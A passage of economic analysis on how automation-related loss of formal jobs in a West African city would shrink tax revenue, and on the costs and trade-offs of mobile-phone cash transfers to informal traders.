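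Governments would also have less money for support. Gmyrek and colleagues point out that low-income countries have much weaker finances and institutions for softening the effects of automation. Georgieva added that tax revenue could fall as production relies more on capital and less on labour. The problem would be worse in a West African city, because formal employees are among the few workers whose employers deduct income tax every month, so each formal job lost would reduce tax revenue.

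Cash payments are the most practical way to reach people outside formal jobs. Cunningham and colleagues found that access to mobile phones is high among all types of urban worker, and GiveDirectly sent its transfers in Kenya by phone. In the middle column of the table, replacing the 269 traders' full losses would cost about 41,000 dalasi a month. But the Kenyan money came from donors outside the region. If a government raised the same sum by taxing the city's remaining salaried workers, those workers would spend less at the stalls, and traders would lose part of the benefit.
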